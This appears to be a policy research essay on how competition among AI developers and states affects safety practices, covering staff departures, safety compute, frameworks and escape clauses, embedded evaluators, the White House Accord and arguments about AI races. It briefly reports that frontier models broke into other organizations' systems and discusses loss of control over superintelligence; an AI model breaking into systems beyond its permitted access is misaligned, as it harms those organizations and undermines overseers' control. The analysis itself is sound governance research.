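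David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October. According to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026), he complained that the company sprinted from launch to launch and left too little room for care. He called the culture "broken" in a radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson was unusually well placed to observe those launches, and his account fits the evidence that launch dates reduce the time for testing. But OpenAI could have been rushing because of ambition or investors' expectations as well as competition from rivals.

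OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni believed they were fired for putting safety before the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI's reply that an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Rivalry gives a company more reason to guard its information, which could make working with outside organizations riskier for employees. Neither side's public account gives rivalry as the reason for the firings.

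Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, made the most explicit accusation about competition. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports his view that they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts that his warning came before that month's calls to slow down.

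Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Anthropic did not immediately comment, though it had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

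Coxon quit two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. That is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it isn't much evidence about Anthropic's safety budget. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure didn't shrink a safety team.

Two well-known departures, from Google and xAI, didn't shrink a safety team. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He thought Google had been careful until Microsoft's new chatbot threatened its search business. Google said it remained committed to a responsible approach. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, left in 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and spoke warmly of xAI.

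### Why people leave and where they go

The clearest sign of a drain is a headcount by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought the others had left one by one as they gave up. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo had left in April, and his count covers only people working on the safety of future AGI, not of existing models. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers were doing similar work on other teams.

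Ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for a loss this large. Suppose each of the 30 researchers had a 15% chance of leaving during those eight months, which would be fairly high, and decided independently. The chance that 14 or more would leave is below one in 10,000. The researchers probably shared a reason for leaving, but it need not have been competition. They had all been through the same boardroom fight, several had lost the same two leaders, and rival companies wanted to hire them.

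Kokotajlo's list of people who left OpenAI includes John Schulman, a co-founder who said publicly that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving. Schulman moved to Anthropic, as Leike had done. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which he described as insulated from short-term commercial pressure. Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI.

Other developers therefore gained some of the researchers OpenAI lost. Competition for scarce researchers can support safety work, because a company that refuses them chips may lose them to one that doesn't. But when a researcher changes companies, the field doesn't grow, and the new employer may not keep them either. Schulman left Anthropic after about six months for a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

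Public statements are also a biased sample of what employees think. People who are content seldom write open letters, and those who leave for more money seldom announce it. But OpenAI used to make departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said in May 2024 that he hadn't known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that it was changing the paperwork. Before then, some unhappy employees presumably kept quiet, so a rise in public complaints after 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse.

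### Figures on safety's share

A company's own records would be better evidence than its former employees' opinions, but few figures are public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives one for Anthropic. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports the extra compute used by the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in 2026. That 20% is unrelated to the company's 2023 promise.

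| Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2% of compute | What OpenAI gave the Superalignment team | Insiders' estimate for a single team |
| About 30 people, then 16 | Staff working on AGI safety at OpenAI in 2024 | Count by a former employee that leaves out other safety work |
| 6% of research and development compute | Anthropic's safety work, July 13–20, 2026 | One week, as estimated by the company |
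| 20% extra compute | OpenAI's safety monitoring, August 2026 | Covers monitoring, not safety research |

These figures have different denominators, so comparing them can't show a trend. Anthropic's 6%, for instance, excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety research would be a smaller share of the company's total compute.

Spending on safety can also grow while its share of the total falls. Anthropic's compute spending rises fourfold each year, by You's estimate. At that rate, compute spending on safety would double each year even if its share halved.

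Spending on outside research is small compared with spending on compute. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $7.5 million in less than two hours.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some support to the idea that competition affects these choices. It says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to advance more slowly. That remark covers measurements of AI-led research and the oversight of agents as well as compute. Anthropic was also campaigning for such coordination, so it had a reason to suggest that coordination would make a difference.

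Products may be a particularly important competing use for the compute that safety research needs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) varies the share of compute that goes to safety, which Gan's race model held fixed. In the new model, shifting extra compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if development is less dangerous to begin with. The best rule Gan tested, which also takes compute from capability research, lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. However, a regulator limits the choices in this model, so the results don't show that competing companies would shift the same compute away from customers.

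### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether safety's share of compute and staff has fallen, researchers would need a quarterly breakdown of both by purpose from each company, going back to at least 2022 and using the same definitions throughout. Staff counts would have to include people who do safety work on other teams, or merging a safety team into another team would look like a cut.

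*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes something close to this for compute. Each company would log all its workloads, including details such as chip-hours, user and model, and publish totals. The proposal mainly separates capability research from everything else, so safety research would need its own category. That category would need a strict definition, because training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen think that a company under pressure could cheat a basic version of the system, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be as large as all the compute budgeted for safety.

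Even an accurate record of a decline wouldn't show that rivals caused it. To test that, researchers could check whether companies refused more of their safety teams' requests for chips in the weeks after a competitor's launch, and whether they refused product teams' requests less often. They could start with OpenAI's quarterly budgets and the requests it turned down from 2023 on.

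## Which safety practices survive competition?

Few AI companies publish what they spend on safety, but many publish safety commitments, so outsiders can track which ones last. Anthropic's leaders argue that competition can improve these commitments through a "race to the top", and the company wants its way of governing risk to be "exportable".

One argument is that a safety practice can spread when a developer adopts it and keeps growing, which shows rivals that they could adopt it and grow too. Customers, employees or governments then come to expect the practice, and other companies copy it to avoid losing sales or staff, or attracting stricter laws. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that Anthropic's aim was to push other companies to do the right thing by setting an example. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that customers want safe products, and compared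 publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests.

Car buyers can understand a crash test, but few AI customers can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. For hidden dangers like this, the argument depends more on governments and employees than on customers.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later, and by March 2025 the evaluator METR had counted 12 published frameworks.

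This is roughly what a race to the top would look like, but Anthropic's example was not the only influence. METR, under an earlier name, had helped to develop the idea and was recommending it to other companies. The British government also asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. So it is hard to tell how many companies would have copied Anthropic if nobody had asked them to. There is much stronger evidence that governments came to expect frameworks than that customers cared about them. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

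The spread of an expensive safeguard is a better test of whether safety practices survive competition than the spread of frameworks, which take few resources to write. The protections against biological weapons that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In Anthropic's published tests, an early version of these classifiers increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%. Two months later, OpenAI introduced similar protections with its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but it had already committed in its own framework to such safeguards once a model became capable enough, and both companies' models were approaching that level at about the same time.

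### Clauses about rivals

Escape clauses, which let a developer relax its safeguards because of what others do, spread along with the frameworks. The best known is in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. Google DeepMind had published a looser clause two months earlier, and Anthropic's framework had included one from the start.

| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the developer may do | Conditions |
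|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Any developer reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
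| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some protections itself | No specific ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A developer builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards against that danger | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |

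The clause that lets Anthropic loosen its own safeguards in response to a rival became much easier to use within 13 months. In 2023 it applied only if a rogue state was about to cause a catastrophe, but by 2024 it could apply if an ordinary competitor had weak safeguards.

OpenAI's last condition limits the damage but does not prevent safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose two companies have safeguards of strength 10 and a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards of strength 2. Either of the first two could lower its safeguards to 3 and still be more protective than the third. Each company may therefore drop almost to the level of the least careful developer, provided it judges that doing so adds little risk.

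In Polborn's model, a player can loosen its restrictions to match the most reckless player without adding any danger. This describes some misuse reasonably well. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a second company prevents little harm by having its own model refuse. But the description fits poorly for AI systems that might escape human control, because each additional unsafe system is another chance for something to go wrong.

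### What Anthropic's 2026 revision did to its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy set safety levels that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company replaced this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

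In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it was responding to competition it expected.

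Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much more demanding. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers of AI that can automate AI research protect their models well enough to withstand most attacks by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyze logs of all critical development work, and test its models' alignment and publish the results. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

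Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, a category it defines by the automation of AI research or a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In November 2026 the company announced that, based on the progress it expected, it had reached this threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must be able to argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk before going on. If all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic must reduce risk at least as much as they do. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic has therefore kept its promise to delay where delay would disadvantage it least, and dropped it where competition is closest. It says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases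 too, but does not commit to doing so.

Anthropic also writes the race to the top into its policy by promising to make a significant effort to match any significantly better safeguard a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Companies rarely say so plainly that rivals made them less willing to pause, though they have an incentive to blame rivals rather than their own ambitions. The employee who led the rewrite also had other reasons, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* of having pushed for the change for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements distorted safety work. The employee also denied that the old policy bound Anthropic as firmly as many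 people thought, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The 2024 escape clause supports this, since it already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of a rival.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nonetheless believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. He asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The employee who led the policy rewrite hoped that other companies would make similar changes. A leading company's example can spread weaker promises as well as stronger ones.

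Anthropic had already made its policy less demanding. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum time between full assessments of its models from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval favored frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, eight days before its stricter security standard came into force, it removed the requirement to protect models from sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that such thefts mattered little to the dangers in question. Anthropic gave technical reasons for both changes and did not mention competitors, though a company under pressure would also find such reasons convenient.

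The 2026 revision added duties too, mostly to disclose information. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other companies create anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk. The trust can also demand a review of any report, in public or in private. Outside reviewers can criticize a report but can't stop a release.

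### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic went further than its policy required. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it announced that six people from METR now had access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

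OpenAI announced something similar about a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The short gap may not be evidence of a race to the top. OpenAI had four agreements to negotiate, so it may well have begun before Anthropic's announcement. Both companies also had the same reason to seek outside approval, since their models had broken into other organizations' systems that summer.

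Inside access already seems to have some value. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, a finding Anthropic probably did not welcome. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot fully check METR's conclusion.

Bank examiners work for an authority that can restrict or close a bank. METR can't restrict Anthropic, and neither arrangement gives evaluators the power to stop a training run.

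### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models don't break into other systems.
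2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord imposes no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding".

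The Accord's wording is weaker than this list suggests. The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies, points out that nobody can break a promise phrased as a belief. The companies use the word "will" only where they agree to meet. The article also objects that the Accord leaves commercial incentives unchanged, because a company still earns more from a better model than from a safer one.

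Much of the Accord repeated earlier commitments. In 2023, companies promised the Biden administration "internal and external security testing" before release, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Of the Accord's six signatories, all but xAI had made that promise. The Accord adds a role for the board and has auditors examine the company's controls as well as its models.

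Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start". On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

Government testing has similarly survived, but in a form that delays releases less. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the government evaluate their models before release. An executive order in June asked companies for early access for a voluntary 30-day review, which officials had cut from 90 days in an earlier draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a victory for the industry.

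### What the surviving practices have in common

| Practice | Main cost to the developer | Does it slow development? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Staff time | No | Spread widely, then became law in California |
| Screening for help with biological weapons | Computing power and some refused requests | Hardly | Anthropic kept it and OpenAI has a similar system |
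| Government tests before release | Days or weeks of delay | A little | More companies agreed, but the review period shrank |
| Evaluators inside the company | Some secrecy and staff time | No | Two companies adopted it in 2026 |
| Security against leading state hackers | Money and slower research | Yes | Anthropic recommends it to the industry but doesn't promise it |
| A promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | Possibly the developer's lead | Yes | Anthropic limited it to cases where rivals are far behind or equally careful |

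Developers have kept or extended safety practices that let them continue at full speed, and weakened those that could make them stop. This difference distinguishes the cases better than cost or visibility does. Low cost helps a practice survive, but Anthropic kept its classifiers even though they were expensive at first. It weakened its promise to pause even though that was the most famous part of its policy.

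Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when half of them depend largely on one company. The practices that slow development are also among the most expensive, so it is hard to tell whether delay or expense explains why some practices don't survive. Exceptions include the models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back in 2026 and Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research, but these are recent and nobody knows whether they will last.

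If the pattern holds, competition affects the four choices unequally. It has done more to weaken promises to pause than promises to test. The tests themselves may have become weaker, because a company can keep its promise to test a model but still give the testers only a few days.

### Could these practices make later limits enforceable?

Supporters of audits and disclosure can reply that a limit on speed would be useless without them. No government can enforce a limit on training unless somebody can check what each company is training. Evaluators with inside access, complete logs and agreed audit methods would make such checks much easier. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

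The history of safety frameworks partly supports this reply. California turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty within about two years, and the Accord's signatories accept that writing their measures into law may eventually make sense. But California mainly required companies to publish a framework and follow it, and they can do so without promising a pause. Penalizing companies for breaking their commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less.

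Auditors would also need to be independent. If companies choose and pay them, auditors could become lenient for the same reason as the garages that inspect cars in Chile. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by excluding reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requiring its oversight trust to approve the choice of reviewer.

Voluntary measures could also take the place of limits. Trump's adviser David Sacks said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he saw little need for more. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the Accord as a step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. If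 developers respond to better safeguards by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model, audits without a limit on pace would reduce risk less than they appear to.

Inside evaluators do more than the Accord does to prepare for a limit, because they learn how a company trains its models and could report a breach. The Accord asks boards to make sure companies fix the problems auditors find, but it doesn't ask companies to stop development until they do. A law could add that requirement without creating a new inspection system.

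## Is the race a cause in itself or a product of beliefs about timelines and advantage?

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in response to careless rivals that, by its own account, had not yet appeared. The intensity of a race always depends on expectations, and people disagree about where these expectations come from. The answer matters because rivals who reach an agreement still hold the same forecasts, and they would remain rivals even if their forecasts improved.

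One view is that competition exists whatever people believe about the future of AI, because companies want the same customers and states distrust each other's power. On this view, they would compete hard even over an ordinary technology.

One view is that developers and states accept serious danger because they expect very capable AI soon and believe that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting lead over everyone else. On this view, ordinary competition wouldn't make them accept such danger. The beliefs lead to risky choices by driving the race, which would fade without them.

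On the feedback view, beliefs and rivalry strengthen each other. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe how this could happen between states. One government invests in AI to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests too, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

### What developers believe about the prize

In Gan's race model, how much a developer loses by falling behind depends on the number of rivals, the size of the prize and how much arriving early matters. A developer can count its rivals but can only guess the other two, so its choices depend on its beliefs as well as on the number of rivals.

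The figures below come from Gan's formula with the other assumptions unchanged. They show how much a month of delay must lower the hazard before a developer accepts the delay.

| Believed size of the prize, as a share of everything at stake | Three developers | Two developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8.25% | 4.25% | 0.25% |
| A tenth | 2.25% | 1.25% | 0.25% |

With three developers, believing in the smaller prize lowers the hurdle more than removing one rival does. With only one developer, the belief makes no difference because that developer wins anyway. The effects of rivalry and the belief in an advantage multiply here, so the contest disappears if either is absent.

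In Tan's winner-takes-all model, even a serious accident doesn't stop the players from racing, because the prize for deploying first remains. Giving the loser a large enough share of the prize removes the pressure to race. Believing that second place is tolerable, even if the prize is unchanged, should also reduce that pressure.

Timelines affect how much arriving early seems to matter. A developer that expects very capable AI in two years has far less time to make up for a lost month than one that expects it in twenty. But a developer that thinks dangerous systems are close also has a reason to test more carefully, so short timelines don't necessarily make all four choices riskier.

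### The German bomb and the missile gap

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) examines two cases in which American experts joined a race against a rival that was not racing.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and refugees from the Nazis saw no reason why Germany would lose that lead. Roosevelt approved an atomic program in October 1941, and at its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP a year.

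German leaders decided against a project comparable to the Manhattan Project in June 1942. They expected an atomic bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Their chief nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, also couldn't guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction six months later, so they did most of their work after Germany had dropped out.

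The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik. That November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". Belfield takes the numbers from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation and later described the secret estimates he had seen there.

| | German atomic bomb | Missile gap |
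|---|---|---|
| What Americans feared | A German lead, and possibly a monopoly on the bomb | Several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960–61, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later |
| What they found out | Germany had no serious bomb program | The Soviet Union had four missiles in 1961, against about 40 American ones |
| What they did next | One scientist resigned, and the project continued | The missile build-up continued |

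Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Army and Navy doubted the highest estimates, but secrecy kept the debate small.

Belfield guesses that the two fears brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the missile build-up by about five years. However, the Air Force had adopted its hurried method of missile development by 1955, so the missile gap can help explain how many missiles the United States built, but not why it started in a hurry.

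Both cases support the view that beliefs start races, but they offer less support for the idea that correcting a belief stops one. Joseph Rotblat, the scientist who resigned, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. His colleagues had the same information, according to a comment on the essay. But the United States was still fighting Japan, and in 1961 it still had a real nuclear rival, so both projects still had some purpose.

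Other readers objected that Belfield had picked cases that suited the argument. Americans have also underestimated a rival. For example, they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. Belfield replied that the essay was a warning and did not try to show which mistake is more common. One reader thought the Manhattan Project was the right decision given what its scientists knew, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible. Belfield agreed that the project was defensible at first, but argued that this makes it even more valuable to find out what a rival is doing.

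### Is China aiming at the same goal?

People were describing AI development as a race before ChatGPT was released. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four common ways of describing AI, and competition was the most frequent. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of such talk from those of an actual race. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its goal of global leadership.

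Ó hÉigeartaigh later took a stronger position on the two countries. Rendall and colleagues quote *The most dangerous fiction*, in which he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke similarly argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near, and that its leaders care more about spreading useful AI through the economy.

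Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) adds newer evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. The article's author co-wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is not an independent assessment.

However, the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have said they want to build AGI, and in its five-year plan of March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths" towards it. Chinese companies invest far less than American ones. Z.ai had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But their lower spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

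Public documents can't rule out a secret project, although one large enough to build superintelligence would be hard to hide. On balance, the evidence suggests that some Chinese companies share American developers' goal but that the Chinese government has not adopted it.

American companies have had reasons to exaggerate China's AI efforts. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But a company can also profit from a true claim, so the motive alone doesn't settle whether China is racing.

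The change of American government in 2025 gives a rough test of the belief view. Officials under President Biden worried that China would reach AGI first and restricted chip sales to slow China down. Some of President Trump's advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. They still talked about winning a race, but by winning they meant getting the world to use American technology, and they argued for selling China more chips. The talk of a race therefore continued without the belief in short timelines, as the rivalry view predicts, but the policy changed along with the belief.

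### Replies from those who think the race is real

Supporters of racing answer that China could join the race later, whatever its present plans. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously. If he is right, a government that waits for proof of a Chinese project may lose its lead. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

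China can be a serious competitor without aiming at superintelligence. Its companies already win customers with models a few months behind the best American ones. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that rivalry will continue, and they also describe a race to AGI among American companies.

If China is close behind, an American lead is less likely to last, and an American company or government gains less by being first. An essay published by the Lowy Institute in January 2026 argues that Chinese developers would probably build a superintelligence soon after an American one, unless the first proved decisive immediately. Arbel and Tokson point out that competitors learned from OpenAI's o1 that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek released its own four months later.

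Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They also take seriously the possibility that self-improving AI could extend a small lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the improvement. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it expected AI to accelerate its research enough to meet its own threshold makes this possibility harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that the gains would stay with one company.

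*AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, distinguishes whether developers are racing from whether racing is in their interest. Developers may be racing even though going fast doesn't benefit them, just as chess champions can play aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their behavior proves that they believe there is a prize for going fast, but they could be wrong about that.

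### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the advantage belief for the sake of argument and try to show that it is a reason not to race. They take the case for an American race to superintelligence to rest on two assumptions. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers:

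1. A rival that expects to be permanently defenseless has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. If spies can steal the technology, the rival may not need to attack, but then the lead is worth little.
2. An AI system that could defeat any army would be disastrous if people lost control of it. The sudden leap in ability needed for a decisive advantage would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
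3. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have overwhelming power inside their own country, which would threaten the democracy they set out to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. Each prefers that both hold back, but if one races, the other should race as well. In their example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two numbers.)

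With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold depends heavily on the state's belief about advantage. If it values racing alone at 9 instead of 2, the threshold rises to one half. If it values racing alone at more than 10, it should race whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore depends on the three dangers being great enough to make a solitary victory unattractive.

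A state's beliefs about its rival also matter. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it put the chance of China building one below 10%, it would wait. An error like the missile gap could therefore lead a state to race when it would otherwise have waited.

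Rendall and colleagues doubt that the first danger is so great. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. Katzke and Futerman's answer is that a rival unaware of superintelligence isn't racing towards it either. Aschenbrenner would reply that the rival may become aware later.

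Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would let the United States slow down near the end and work on safety. Katzke and Futerman think a large lead would provoke an attack, while a close race would leave no time to slow down. Rendall and colleagues add that a government would have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

The trap argument applies mainly to states. OpenAI doesn't expect Google to bomb its data centers, and both companies can earn money from AI that falls far short of superintelligence.

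### If competition or beliefs changed alone

| | Competition eases but advantage beliefs stay strong | Advantage beliefs weaken but competition continues |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry view | The four choices become less risky | Little changes, because companies still need customers and states still distrust each other |
| Belief view | Any relief is brief, because people expect new rivals or secret projects | Companies compete as they do in other industries, and pausing becomes much easier |
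| Feedback view | Relief lasts only if the rivals' visible restraint also weakens the beliefs | Risk falls slowly, as each side waits to see whether the other has changed |

In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons. Soviet leaders believed the United States would cheat on the treaty banning them, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The Soviet Union took more risks than before even though the competition had eased. If an AI developer paused without letting anyone check, its rivals might not believe it either.

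By late 1961 American leaders knew that the missile gap was heavily in their favor, but they continued to build missiles. This counts against the view that a race is simply a product of beliefs about advantage. The continuing rivalry may have kept the program going, but so could the money and careers already committed to it.

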